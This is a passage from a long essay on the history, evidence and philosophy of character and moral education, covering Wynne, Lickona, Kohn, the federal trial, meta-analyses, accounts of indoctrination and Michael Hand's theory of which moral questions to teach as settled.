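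Wynne's remedy was to teach good habits before moral reasoning. He pointed out that adults can watch a child honour her parents but can only infer that she loves them. He thought most moral tests were mundane, such as telling the truth when a lie would be convenient, so the homework question is much closer to what he had in mind than Heinz and the drug. He wanted schools to reinforce good conduct through stories, rituals, awards and close contact with adults, and to punish bad conduct firmly. He accepted debate about hard cases, but only late, after students had long practice in behaving well.

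He also argued that Hartshorne and May's results did not contradict the tradition, because moral formation takes many influences over many years and we should expect a single limited programme to have a tiny effect. This is a fair point, but it is a problem for anyone selling a programme. It also means that no trial of a single programme could count against the tradition.

Wynne was unusual in accepting the charge of indoctrination. He concluded that school "is and should and must be inherently indoctrinative" because children cannot assess most of the beliefs they need and cannot refuse to come to school. For him, the only questions left were what to indoctrinate and whether to do it openly. But a six-year-old who takes "don't hit people" on trust can still hear the reason for it, and can question that reason when she is older. Wynne showed that children have to accept many beliefs before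 they can judge them, but not that adults have to withhold the reasons.

Alan Lockwood, the critic of values clarification, replied in the same issue. He agreed that a school that ignored ethics was misguided, but called the great tradition "a fanciful construction" that only a very selective reading of Western philosophy could support. Wynne himself had mentioned that Athens put Socrates to death over the moral training he gave young men, so the tradition evidently included conflicting views.

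### Agreeing on a list

A programme that teaches virtues needs a list of them, and by 1990 Americans seemed able to agree on one. Schmidt (1990), in *Despite Controversy, Consensus Grows On the Need To Teach Values in Schools*, reported that New Jersey had endorsed four core values: civic responsibility, respect for the natural environment, respect for others and respect for oneself. Mississippi's board of education approved a report listing 25, including compassion, tolerance and due process of law. A Maryland commission had earlier proposed ten objectives for character and eight for citizenship.

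Honesty is not among New Jersey's four, though presumably it comes under respect for others. People could agree on such lists partly because the words were so general. Richard Baer, who had criticised the worksheet on pregnancy, complained to Schmidt that he was not sure what a teacher could do with them. New Hampshire went further and required schools to build character lessons into the whole curriculum. The public then wanted to know exactly what teachers would teach and how, and the state had to delay the plan.

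In *My 45-Year Journey as a Moral and Character Educator*, Lickona (2014) names ten virtues that he thinks nearly all philosophical, cultural and religious traditions affirm. Four are the classical virtues of wisdom, justice, fortitude and self-control. The others are love, gratitude, humility, integrity, hard work and a positive attitude. Only self-control appears under the same name in Hutchins's code of 1917, although the code includes virtues closely similar to several of the others.

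Lickona answers the question "Whose values?" by saying that some values bind everyone, including people who would rather ignore them. We can recognise these values by asking whether we would want everybody to act on them in a similar situation. The test works well for copying homework, because nobody could trust a mark if everyone copied. It is much less useful for judging a positive attitude, which many decent people lack. Two people can also apply it sincerely to abortion and still disagree.

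Federal funding followed the agreement. According to Oldham and McLoughlin (2025), in *Character Education Research*, supporters launched a national coalition, the Character Education Partnership, in 1993, and the next year Congress passed a law providing grants for character programmes. *Integrative Ethical Education* reports that by the early 2000s, 47 states had received federal funds for character education and 14 had made it compulsory.

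### What happened in the classroom

Lickona had the most ambitious idea of what a programme should do. With Kevin Ryan, he defined good character as knowing, loving and doing the good. His plan for schools had twelve parts, nine for the classroom and three for the whole school and its work with parents. The parts included moral lessons, but also class meetings, fair discipline and the example teachers set.

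Lickona describes Billy, a nine-year-old who got into fights almost every day. His father was in prison and his mother was an alcoholic. Billy's teacher and the school counsellor asked him to look after a six-year-old in a wheelchair. His job was to help the boy on and off the bus, eat lunch with him and protect him in the playground, and he lost it for the rest of the day if he fought. The fighting fell sharply, and his teacher saw a tear in his eye when the younger boy was off sick. This is one case, told by an advocate, but it shows how different character education can be from reciting a list of virtues, since nobody seems to have lectured Billy.

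The commercial programmes were simpler and reached many more children. One publisher in San Antonio told Schmidt that 42,000 classrooms used its materials. The Jefferson Center for Character Education, in California, taught children a routine called STAR, which began with stopping to consider their goals. A defender of these lessons wrote in Education Week in 1993 that they gave children an alternative to excuses like "The dog ate my homework", and that a child who understood honesty would see that she had a choice and was responsible for it. The Center, whose head said he was in the advertising business, also had children design a box for "Considerate Cereal" and list the ingredients.

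### Kirschenbaum changes his mind

While these programmes spread, two founders of values clarification partly accepted their approach. By 1988 Merrill Harmin wished that he and his colleagues had presented "a more balanced picture", in which teachers helped students both to clarify their own values and to adopt society's moral values. Howard Kirschenbaum went further and described his journey from values clarification to character education in a 2000 article, which Dabdoub quotes at length.

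By then he had a practical reason to change his approach, since hardly any school wanted the old method. He wrote that a principal would rather be accused of having asbestos in the classroom ceilings than of teaching values clarification. But he also thought the method had a "fatal flaw": "It took traditional values for granted." He and his colleagues had assumed that students already had enough decency, fairness and strength of character to choose well once they had looked at their feelings and the alternatives. He now thought many did not. He admitted that he had been so intent on avoiding authoritarian moralising that he had refused to see the harm in his own approach.

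His new position combined the two traditions. He wanted schools to "teach, model, and facilitate" character traits, moral virtues, civic values and "responsible self-direction". The last of these had always been the aim of values clarification. A teacher following this advice could tell Ginger that cheating is wrong and why, and still ask the student with the sick grandmother what her alternatives are.

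Kirschenbaum's explanation is plausible, but he did not establish it through research. The outcome studies showed that values clarification seldom changed what researchers measured. They did not show that it failed because students lacked a moral foundation, and the exercises may have been too slight to change anybody. His explanation would help explain why he kept recommending the method to counsellors, since most of their adult clients presumably have the foundation he thought schoolchildren needed first.

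### Kohn's attack, and what defenders could say

The education writer Alfie Kohn made the fullest attack on the revival after visiting schools known for their character programmes. In *How Not to Teach Values*, Kohn (1997) called most of what he had seen "a collection of exhortations and extrinsic inducements" meant to make children work harder and do as they were told.

Kohn described a Chicago kindergarten where the first rule on the wall was "We will obey the teachers." At a charter school near Boston, the headmaster said that the virtues were not open to debate, and a first-grade teacher asked for examples of obedience, then cut off the answers because it was time for a spelling test. One company's multiple-choice test asked why parents might not allow their children freedom of choice. The correct answer was that children do not always show they are responsible enough. Kohn chose his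 examples to make a case, and he did not count how many lessons were like this. But the test questions came from the publisher, so the programmes' defenders can't blame them on a few bad teachers.

Wynne would not have been embarrassed, since he listed obedience among his own aims. Others in the movement did want discussion. A writer in Education Week in 1999 called dialogue and inquiry essential to character education. The same writer defended a "virtues approach", which judges character by how students behave, against a "views approach", which judges it by whether they hold approved opinions about race or the environment. An AI tutor could follow that distinction by being firm about cheating and leaving environmental policy open. However, the distinction doesn't answer Kohn's complaint, because a school can drill children in virtues as easily as in opinions.

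Kohn's best evidence concerned rewards. At a Californian school, well-behaved classes earned "Bonus Bucks" towards an ice cream party. He cited experiments in which people rewarded for a kind act became less likely to think of themselves as kind, and attributed the act to the reward. Other researchers had found that children often rewarded for helping and sharing were less likely to keep doing so. Cause and effect may be reversed in some of these latter findings, since parents have more reason to offer rewards to a child who doesn't like sharing. The experiments still give schools a good reason not to reward virtue. Kohn thought awards such as Student of the Month were worse because they turned classmates into rivals.

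Kohn also thought the movement blamed children for problems adults had made. A Jefferson Center video opened with young people in handcuffs and attributed crime to the decay of American values, without mentioning unemployment or inequality. Social psychologists had shown how much behaviour depends on the situation, and Kohn concluded that schools should change the classroom and stop trying to "fix the kids". Hartshorne and May had said something similar in 1930. Lickona could fairly reply that he had never asked schools to choose between changing the classroom and changing the child. Billy's teachers gave him someone to look after, and this new situation seems to have changed him.

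Kohn called the movement's agenda conservative because its lists of values stressed hard work, loyalty and respect for authority. He suspected that "responsibility" often meant compliance. At a school where he had taught, the principal told students to take responsibility, meaning they should turn in friends who used drugs. Kohn preferred empathy and scepticism, the two values that Deborah Meier and Paul Schwarz had proposed at their school in New York. But these are also a list, and conservative parents might well question who chose it. The charge of conservatism fits Wynne and the Boston headmaster better than it fits New Jersey, whose values included respect for the natural environment.

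Finally, Kohn thought that directive teaching could not work, because children have to construct moral ideas for themselves. He denied that this led to relativism and wanted adults to offer guidance and challenges, but he thought that trying to instil virtues "dooms the project". An earlier experiment by Lickona counts against a claim this strong. As a doctoral student in the 1960s, Lickona tried four ways of teaching six-year-olds that intentions matter. The children had to say who was naughtier, a boy who smashed one cup in a temper or one who accidentally broke eight while putting them away. Three of the methods followed the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought children learn this by comparing points of view and dealing with other children. In the fourth, Lickona simply explained the idea. All four worked, and the change lasted at least a month. The children who had heard the explanation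 made the largest gains and were best at applying the idea to new stories about lying.

Lickona measured what children said about broken cups, not whether they became kinder to clumsy classmates. His teaching also gave them a reason, which a drill in saying "please" does not. So the experiment supports directive teaching that gives reasons, but it does not weaken Kohn's case against slogans and ice cream parties.

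### The first attempts to find out what works

The Child Development Project, which ran in elementary schools, came close to what Kohn was asking for. Eric Schaps, who led it, told Walters that the "hidden curriculum" mattered more than what teachers told children. The question was whether pupils experienced their school as a caring community that valued them and needed their contribution. At the time of the interview, about 50 schools were taking part, from Louisville, Kentucky, to Cupertino, California.

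Its successor, Caring School Community, was one of the programmes that the What Works Clearinghouse examined in 2007. The US Department of Education had set up the Clearinghouse in 2002 to rate teaching programmes. Viadero (2007) reports in *Proof of Positive Effect Found for Only a Few Character Programs* that the reviewers collected 93 studies of 41 character programmes. Only 18 of the studies, covering 13 of the programmes, met their standards of evidence.

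Two programmes received a "positive" rating, which meant that at least two studies had found significant benefits and none had found the opposite. Positive Action, a commercial programme from Idaho, received it for behaviour and academic achievement, and Too Good for Drugs and Violence received it for students' knowledge, attitudes and values. Caring School Community was among seven that the reviewers called "potentially positive", and it had more evidence than most. The Clearinghouse's appendix lists two studies of its effect on behaviour, with 16 schools and 2,336 students, and two of its effect on knowledge, attitudes and values, with 10 schools and 2,303 students.

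The reviewers found "no discernible effects" for two well-known programmes, the Heartwood Ethics Curriculum, which uses children's literature, and Facing History and Ourselves. Heartwood's founder told Viadero, "We had good findings when nobody did research." She had some grounds for complaint. The verdict on Heartwood rested on one study in four schools, and the verdict on Facing History on one study of 346 students in five schools. With so few schools, one difficult year group or one gifted teacher can hide a modest benefit, so "no discernible effects" means little more than that the reviewers could not tell whether the programmes worked.

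Marvin Berkowitz, a professor of character education, thought the Clearinghouse's standards were scientifically fair but hard to meet in schools. His own 2005 review had found 33 promising programmes, compared with the Clearinghouse's nine, which shows how much the count depended on what evidence a reviewer would accept. A large randomised trial could settle more than either review, and the Department of Education was already running one.

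### The federal trial

The department's contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, randomly assigned 84 elementary schools in six states either to adopt one of seven programmes, including Positive Action, or to carry on as before. Others, such as PATHS and Second Step, mainly taught children to handle their feelings and get on with other people. Love in a Big World, from Nashville, was closer to the revival's ideal. It gave children 30 weeks of reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty and self-control. The researchers followed 6,660 children from the start of third grade in 2004 to the end of fifth grade in 2007, roughly ages eight to eleven. Each year they compared the two groups of schools on 20 measures of social and emotional skills, behaviour, schoolwork and school atmosphere.

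A programme that has no effect will still show a statistically significant difference in about one of every 20 comparisons. The table compares this rate with the results in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010).

| Analysis | Effects estimated | Significant ones to expect by chance | Significant ones found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven programmes together, year by year | 60 | 3 | 2 |
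| Each programme separately, year by year | 420 | 21 | 16 (9 helpful, 7 harmful) |
| Each programme separately, growth over the three years | 126 | 6 | 6 (2 helpful, 4 harmful) |
| By gender, year by year | 54 | 3 | 8 |
| By children's initial level of risk, year by year | 270 | 14 | 41 |

The first three rows are what we would expect if none of the seven programmes made a difference. The last two exceed what chance would produce, so the programmes may have affected some children differently from others, but Ruby and Doolittle concluded that they had not improved outcomes for particular subgroups. Schools that followed their programme closely did no better than schools that didn't. Love in a Big World seemed to make children more altruistic in the first year. By the third year that effect had gone, and children in its schools felt less safe and were less engaged in learning than children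 in the comparison schools. With 420 estimates, a few such reversals will occur by chance.

The comparison schools also taught character. Sparks (2010), in *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study*, reports that between 68% and 72% of teachers in the programme schools said they used an activity to address a character education goal, compared with between 20% and 36% in the comparison schools. The official summary by the Social and Character Development Research Consortium calls such activities "standard practice" in the comparison schools. The programmes also did not change teachers' own behaviour, such as how often they modelled politeness or involved students in decisions. Greta Massetti, an investigator at one of the sites, told On Board (*Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010) that schools in Buffalo used common strategies whether or not they were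 in the study. She added that the data could not show exactly why the programmes had made no difference.

Several of the local investigators were unhappy with the analysis. Brian Flay, who had led the Positive Action team in Illinois and was married to the programme's founder, said that effects take longer to appear in poor inner-city neighbourhoods, and that children who stayed in the programme until eighth grade later showed less bullying and substance abuse. Mark Greenberg, who studied PATHS, argued that if 80% of children have no behaviour problems at the start, an average over everyone will hide the benefit to the rest. Indeed, a programme that improved the remaining 20% by 0.5 standard deviations would raise the overall average by only 0.1.

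Allen Ruby, who co-wrote the report, replied in Sparks's article that every research team had agreed to the sample and the design beforehand and had expected an effect on all the children. He asked why a school should run the programme for everyone if only the troubled minority benefits. This seems right as an answer to the developers, who were selling to whole schools, but some of the programmes may still have helped some of the children.

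### What the syntheses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies by converting each into an effect size, g. This is the difference between the average scores of the programme and comparison groups, measured in standard deviations. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs* (2023), by Brown, McGrath and colleagues, including Berkowitz, pooled 214 studies from before the end of 2017, with 307,512 participants. The average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.19 to 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in a programme would do better than about 59% of the comparison group, up from 50% without the programme.

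Brown and colleagues found signs that studies with good results were more likely to be published. When they corrected for this, the average effect fell but remained above zero. Kohlberg's dilemma discussion was one of three programmes that did better than average in several studies, which fits the earlier reviews. Single-session programmes also had larger effects, though there were few of them. One lesson seems unlikely to change character more than a year of lessons, so perhaps researchers tested the students while the lesson was still fresh in their minds.

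The figure also covers more kinds of programme than the paper's title suggests. Oldham and McLoughlin point out that Brown's team counted any programme meant to foster "positive student development", including drug prevention. They find problems in the other recent syntheses too. In 2019 William Jeynes pooled 52 studies with over 225,000 participants and found larger effects on behaviour than on achievement, but the studies averaged only 1.88 out of 3 for quality. Another synthesis covered only mathematics results in Indonesia.

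Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues applied stricter design standards in *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes*, a preprint released in November 2024. They registered their plan in advance and included only randomised trials, 66 in all, with 9,978 students in schools and universities. In the 45 trials that compared moral teaching with a control group, the average effect was 0.54 standard deviations, which puts the average taught student ahead of about 71% of the controls. The outcomes were moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character, so a student could improve a good deal by learning to notice and reason about moral problems, as Kohlberg's students did, without behaving any differently.

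*Social and Emotional Learning Programs and Students' Prosocial Behavior*, a newer meta-analysis, appeared in the *Review of Educational Research* in April 2026. It covers programmes of the same broad family as PATHS and Second Step. It examines an outcome closer to conduct, voluntary behaviour meant to benefit other people, which is roughly what Hartshorne and May were trying to measure when they handed out pencil cases.

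### Why the trial and the syntheses disagree

Teachers in the comparison schools also used character activities, but the overlap they reported probably doesn't fully explain the federal result. Suppose that these activities raise a child's score by 0.24, and that about 70% of teachers used them in the programme schools and 28% in the others, the midpoints of the two ranges. The expected difference between the two groups of schools is then roughly 0.24 × (0.70 − 0.28), or about 0.10. Even a large trial could easily miss a difference that small on any one measure, but this trial made 60 comparisons. If each had only a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference, about 15 should have come out significant, and two did. The measures overlap, so this isn't a strict test, but it suggests that either the schools were even more alike than the teachers' answers imply, or the true effect of such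 programmes on these outcomes is well below 0.24.

There is good reason to suspect that the published average is too high. Suppose a programme's real effect is 0.10 and many teams test it, each with 50 students in the programme and 50 outside it. A team would need to find an effect of about 0.39 for it to be significant. If only significant benefits are published, the published effects will average about 0.48, nearly five times the real one. Real journals are less selective, and Brown's team corrected for selection as well as they could, but such corrections depend on guesses about unpublished studies. The federal trial avoided this problem because the government was going to publish the result whatever it was.

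Oldham and McLoughlin reviewed 981 articles that describe their subject as character education and found that 72% of the quantitative studies did not use a valid measure. To count as valid, a questionnaire had to have been through a factor analysis, a statistical check on whether its questions vary together as its designers intended. This standard was not especially high, since a questionnaire could meet it and still record only what children know they are supposed to say.

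A noisy questionnaire makes a programme's real effects look smaller, but questions that echo the lessons can make the programme look better than it is. A class that has spent a month on the word "respect" will probably score higher on questions about respect than a comparison class without that practice, whether or not the pupils treat each other better. Because bad measures can distort results in either direction, we can't use the 72% figure to work out how much to adjust the average effect. The figure is a warning about the field, but it doesn't show how many of the 214 studies reviewed by Brown's team were faulty, because it comes from a different set of studies and theirs included much that nobody calls character education.

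Oldham and McLoughlin found that 70% of the studies that tested a programme had not assigned students at random. Only 7% had an active control group, which does another new activity instead of the moral lessons. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of the moral content from that of a keen visitor and a break from the usual timetable. Basarkod's requirement of random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because a randomised study can still lack an active control group.

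That makes another result from Basarkod and colleagues more useful than their 0.54. In 38 trials, researchers compared two kinds of ethics teaching, so both groups had the novelty and the attention. Lessons with student discussion did better than lessons where information went only from teacher to student, and comparisons with ordinary control groups also favored discussion. Lickona's work with six-year-olds showed that explanation can work too, and most teachers who lead discussions also explain things.

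It is less clear what makes a discussion effective. Katsarov (2021) reviewed courses in research integrity, which teach researchers not to fabricate data or steal credit. The most effective courses got people emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Courses that relied mainly on intellectual deliberation, which many people consider the best way to teach ethics, did significantly worse. If the same holds for schoolchildren, a tutor that calmly leads a student through the arguments about copying homework may achieve less than one that gets her to work out what she will say to her friend the next morning.

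## Which moral questions to teach as settled

Few people want an AI tutor to handle the homework question and the abortion question in the same way. Philosophers of education have tried to explain the difference. On their approach, a tutor would choose between teaching, neutrality and clarification separately for each question. They needed a definition of indoctrination, so that teachers could avoid it, and a test for which questions to leave open.

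### Telling five-year-olds not to hit

Hardly anyone would call it indoctrination when a teacher tells five-year-olds not to hit each other, so an account of indoctrination that includes this is probably wrong.

Some accounts define indoctrination by what the teacher teaches. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, describes a popular one on which indoctrination means teaching an ideology, a connected set of values and rigid beliefs about how the world is or should be. On this account, a teacher who tells children not to hit isn't indoctrinating them, because that rule is too small to be an ideology. But she wouldn't be indoctrinating them if she said that the police take away anyone who hits, either, which seems too lenient. Civics teachers would be indoctrinating their students, because liberal democracy is an ideology. Defenders can reply that only false or unjustified ideologies count, but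 people who accuse a school of indoctrination usually disagree with the school about whether what it teaches is false or unjustified.

Other accounts define indoctrination by its method, as getting students to believe something without letting them weigh it rationally. "Don't hit, look, she's crying" gives a reason that a five-year-old can grasp, but "Because I said so" doesn't, so these accounts imply that nearly all parents sometimes indoctrinate their children. Skilled indoctrinators are a bigger problem for these accounts, because they do give reasons. A pupil can learn the standard arguments for a creed, with a rebuttal for every objection, and still seem indoctrinated.

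Ivan Snook, writing in New Zealand in 1972, thought that teachers indoctrinate when they intend pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. He accepted that a teacher who deliberately taught that Melbourne is the capital of Australia would count as indoctrinating. The teacher of the five-year-olds probably hopes that no classmate will talk them into hitting, and it is hard to say whether that means "regardless of the evidence". A sincere zealot may expect all the evidence to support him, and so never intend anyone to ignore it. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, objects that a pupil who can no longer think for herself is equally badly off whether or not anyone intended it. This objection matters for AI tutors, which may flatter a student into a belief even if their makers intend only to be helpful.

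The remaining way to identify indoctrination is by its result. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whose account Siegel (2009) examines closely in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, say that indoctrination produces a closed mind. People with closed minds are so attached to a belief's being true that they can't or won't give due regard to reasons against it. On this account, whether the teacher has indoctrinated her pupils depends on whether, at fifteen, they can think sensibly about self-defence or boxing, which nobody can tell by watching her for a morning.

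Siegel thinks the deeper fault is holding beliefs without regard to evidence, and that a closed mind is one form of it. Callan and Arena answer that credulity and laziness can also make people hold beliefs this way, but that making students lazy isn't indoctrination. The dispute matters for a student who believes whatever a chatbot tells her. Only Siegel's account covers her, because she isn't closed-minded, since she would change her view as soon as another chatbot disagreed.

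Two later versions explain how a mind becomes closed. Taylor, in *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), argues that philosophers have focused too much on one teacher and one pupil, when closed minds come from a system in which many people with authority play a part. Ranalli, in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, looks for beliefs that come with a warning against taking the alternatives seriously. This account gives the most natural result for the five-year-olds. Telling them "don't hit" is ordinary teaching, but adding "only a wicked child would ask why not" is the start of indoctrination. However, someone who dismisses flat-earth theories without considering them also has a closed mind on that point, and seems no worse off. Ranalli therefore accepts that some indoctrination may be harmless.

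In politics, people use the word "indoctrination" much more loosely. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), a post on the Blog of the APA, argues that many people who make the accusation are only objecting to content they find distasteful. In *Does indoctrination still matter?*, Hand (2025) responds to theorists who have called indoctrination impossible, unavoidable or even desirable. He still thinks it is a distinctive vice of teaching.

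### Peters's paradox

Five-year-olds learn not to hit long before they can defend the rule. The British philosopher R. S. Peters saw this as part of a general problem, which he called the paradox of moral education. Moral education aims to produce adults who act on reasons, but it has to begin with children who mostly can't, and who therefore "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* that many people do learn to act on reasons, so the paradox isn't a contradiction. The puzzle is how habits a child never chose can lead to independent judgement rather than prevent it.

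Harðarson thinks John Locke came close to solving it in the 1690s. Locke held that whatever desire or discomfort presses hardest on us usually decides what we do. He gives the example of a drunkard who knows that drink is ruining him but goes to the tavern anyway because he misses his companions. But people can also pause to judge a desire before acting on it. This can produce a stronger desire to do the right thing, provided they are used to pausing and listening to reasons. Locke thought that this takes training, and that a child who never submits to other people's reason is unlikely to submit to his own later. On this view, a child who is made to stop before hitting is practising something she will need in order to think.

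Locke also wanted parents to make children love praise and dread disgrace. Harðarson concedes that some people who grow up this way simply conform. Locke advised parents to reason with children early as well, because they "love to be treated as Rational Creatures sooner than is imagined". It seems likely that this reasoning is what leads children to do more than conform, but Locke was generalising from bringing up other people's children, and Peters considered this a question for research on child development.

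Michael Hand, whose theory has dominated the recent debate, deals with part of the paradox by definition. He separates moral formation, which shapes children's habits and feelings, from moral inquiry, which concerns their beliefs about what justifies a rule. Ferkany notes in a review of Hand's book that Hand uses the word "indoctrination" only for beliefs. By that definition, a teacher who praises and scolds five-year-olds until they stop hitting isn't indoctrinating them. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because a child who is scolded every time she hits will presumably come to believe that hitting is wrong. Hand's answer is that formation is defensible only if it is accompanied by inquiry into the reasons.

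### Three tests for an open question

By the time students are old enough to ask a tutor about abortion, they can follow arguments on both sides, and the teacher needs to know whether to steer them. Philosophers have proposed three main tests for a controversial question, one that teachers should treat as open:

- The behavioural test asks whether people in fact disagree about it.
- The epistemic test, which Robert Dearden set out in 1981, asks whether people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason.
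- The political test asks whether the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and equal citizenship, leave it unsettled.

The table applies them to the homework and abortion questions, and to a third on which the last two tests disagree.

| Question | Behavioural test | Epistemic test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to let my friend copy my homework? | Probably settled among adults, perhaps open among students | Settled | Settled, since it is unfair under shared rules |
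| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Open, unless one side has a decisive argument | Open, though perhaps not whether it should be legal |
| Is gay sex wrong? | Open | Settled, according to Hand: it is not | Open, though not whether gay people have equal rights |

The behavioural test, which treats a question as open if people disagree about it, is the easiest to apply because anyone can look up a poll. But it leaves unclear whose disagreement counts and how much is enough. If most students in a class shared answers, a teacher who polled them would have to treat copying as an open question, and become more neutral about it as cheating increased. Ranalli gives the example of Holocaust denial. Some people deny that the Holocaust happened, but a teacher who staged a serious debate about it would mislead the class into thinking the deniers were well informed.

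The epistemic test avoids this, but *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education* (Clayton and Stevens, 2019) distinguishes two ways of reading it. On one reading, a question is open if sensible, well-informed people disagree about it. On the other, which Clayton and Stevens think is Hand's real view, a question is open if the evidence and arguments support more than one answer, and disagreement is only a sign that they may. The second reading is better, since clever people make mistakes and whole societies can agree on something false. But it requires somebody to judge the arguments, and on abortion some people on each side think theirs are decisive. Each would sincerely apply the test and conclude that their own answer is settled.

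The political test is meant for a society in which people who disagree about religion and morality have to share schools. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to justify a society's basic rules without relying on any religion or moral theory that reasonable citizens dispute. A teacher who follows this test insists that gay people have the same rights as everyone else, but doesn't challenge a devout pupil's belief that gay sex is a sin. Under the epistemic test, Hand would have her show the pupil what is wrong with the arguments for that belief. He includes prohibitions on masturbation and homosexual acts among the standards that children should learn to reject.

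Clayton and Stevens find the Rawlsian approach more appealing, although they admit that it too depends on contested ideas about who counts as reasonable. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that it either leads to absurd results or has to undermine itself to escape them. The approach also has limits on factual questions. Bezalel, in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, finds that neither the behavioural nor the political test can guide teaching about conspiracy theories. Many people believe these theories, and a commitment to equal citizenship doesn't settle whether astronauts landed on the moon. Bezalel considers the epistemic test necessary but not sufficient for this purpose. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks the search for a criterion rests on false assumptions.

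A cautious school could teach an answer as settled only when the epistemic and political tests both support doing so. It could then be firm about copying and leave abortion open, but this approach would have a drawback in cases like the third. A gay student might reasonably feel let down by a school that defends his rights but won't say that he is doing nothing wrong.

### Why "do not cheat" is on Hand's list

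Hand, in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), starts from three claims that are hard to hold together. Moral education aims to get children to accept moral standards and believe them justified. Reasonable people disagree about what morality requires and why. And to teach something as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination. If all three are true without exception, moral education is impossible or wrong. Hand's way out is to show that the disagreement doesn't extend to everything. His argument runs roughly like this:

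1. To hold a moral standard is to intend to keep it, to feel bad about breaking it and to keep it by habit. It is also to expect the same of everyone else and to support some penalty for those who don't comply. Because we impose moral standards on other people, we owe them a good justification.
2. People everywhere live with three facts. They are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so anybody might win a fight. They care less about strangers than about themselves and their families. And there is not enough of everything to go round.
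3. Together these facts make any human group prone to conflict and to breakdowns in cooperation. Hand follows the philosopher David Copp in calling this the problem of sociality.
4. Sympathy and self-interest help, but they don't reliably keep the peace. People need a further motive, and they get it when nearly everyone holds certain standards as moral ones.
5. Everyone therefore has good reason to hold those standards, and this reason doesn't depend on already accepting morality.

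Hand thinks this supports standards that prohibit killing and causing harm, stealing and extorting, and lying and cheating, and that require people to treat others fairly, keep promises and help those in need. This short list does not include hard work or good health, which the Children's Morality Code of 1917 demanded, or any duty to one's country.

Teachers should teach the standards on the list directively, along with the reasons for them, and teach contested standards non-directively. Besides eating meat, Hand's examples of contested matters include smacking children, giving offence, paying for private schooling and voting in elections.

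The list doesn't resolve every case. It includes both of the rules that conflict for the student with the sick grandmother, so a tutor could teach both as settled and still have no settled answer for her. Because Hand sorts standards rather than decisions like hers, something like values clarification could still help once the student accepts the standards.

Hand also thinks a class can have a real discussion about a settled question. Most children know that they shouldn't cheat, but few have learned why, and they can work out the reasons together. He borrows the philosopher Laurance Splitter's idea that a teacher may create an "illusion of unsettlement" to start the inquiry. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that presenting a justified standard as a matter of reasonable disagreement is close to deception. A teacher can avoid the problem by saying that cheating is wrong and asking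 the class to find the best explanation of why.

### The student who steals sweets

The philosopher John White imagines a pupil who has followed Hand's argument. She can see that society would break down if everyone stole. But society will carry on if she steals sweets after school, so the argument gives her no reason not to.

Hand answers that the argument isn't meant for the moment of temptation. What should stop her then is her habit of not stealing and the shame she would feel. The argument is for calmer moments, when she wonders whether to keep the habit at all. But she might decide in a calm moment to seem honest and cheat whenever it is safe. Hand has three replies:

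- If everyone reasoned like her, cooperation would collapse, and there must be something wrong with a reason that looks good only while most people ignore it.
- Other people can partly see what we are like, so pretending to be honest, at all times and with everyone close to us, may cost more than being honest.
- Human beings are not purely selfish, and she has some reason to care about the people she harms.

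The first reply is weak. Taking the back road to avoid traffic makes sense only while most drivers don't, but avoiding traffic is still a good reason to take it. Hartshorne and May's results are a problem for the second reply, because they suggest that children can be honest in one kind of situation and dishonest in another. Someone who cheats only on homework may not need to do much pretending. The third reply is much better, and Hand calls it the most important. But it relies on sympathy, and another critic, David Aldridge, concluded from this that teachers should focus on cultivating sympathy rather than on the justification (quoted in Prendergast, 2025, *On Justification in Moral Education*).

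White would start with cases like that of three-year-old Jason, who pushes over his little sister. Their mother says, "Look, you've hurt her", and tells him to give her a cuddle. White thinks his sister's pain gives Jason a reason not to push her, without any deeper justification. Hand objects that White hasn't fully explained why her pain counts as a justification. Prendergast defends White by comparing morality with mathematics, where children learn to add properly without any theory of what numbers are. She would let teachers use several kinds of reasons.

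For the homework question this seems right. A tutor can say that sharing is unfair to the classmates who did the work, and that the friend won't learn anything, without mentioning scarcity or the breakdown of society. The comparison with mathematics fails only for the rare student who asks why she should care about other people at all. Hand wrote an argument for that student, but White has none to offer her.

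### Who decides, and whom the argument leaves out

Hand's theory is a form of contractarianism, the view that moral rules are justified because people benefit when everyone follows them. Clayton and Stevens name eleven prominent philosophers who reject it, including Rawls and Derek Parfit. If reasonable disagreement makes a theory contested, then Hand's is contested, and teaching it as settled would be indoctrination by his definition.

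Hand can answer most of this. He claims only that nobody can seriously deny that human groups face the problem or that these standards ease it, not that his argument is the only justification for the standards or accounts for the whole of morality. Clayton and Stevens themselves grant that his opponents mostly agree that theft and harm are wrong. So the standards are more secure than the theory behind them. But people agree less once they have to say what each standard covers. Many philosophers who reject contractarianism think fairness requires giving priority to the worst off, which goes well beyond "don't copy".

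The more damaging objection is that rules for mutual benefit may leave out anyone who can neither help nor harm the rest. Hand replies that nobody belongs permanently to a class of helpless people, since someone weak in one way may be strong in another, and that we sympathize with helpless people anyway. Clayton and Stevens answer with the example of people born centuries from now. These people can't help or harm us, and we feel only faint sympathy for them, so Hand's argument gives us no firm reason to leave them a habitable planet. Hand sometimes says that his account is partial and that other standards could be added if someone justified them. Clayton and Stevens doubt that he can simply add them, because a morality of mutual benefit sometimes conflicts with one of equal concern for everybody.

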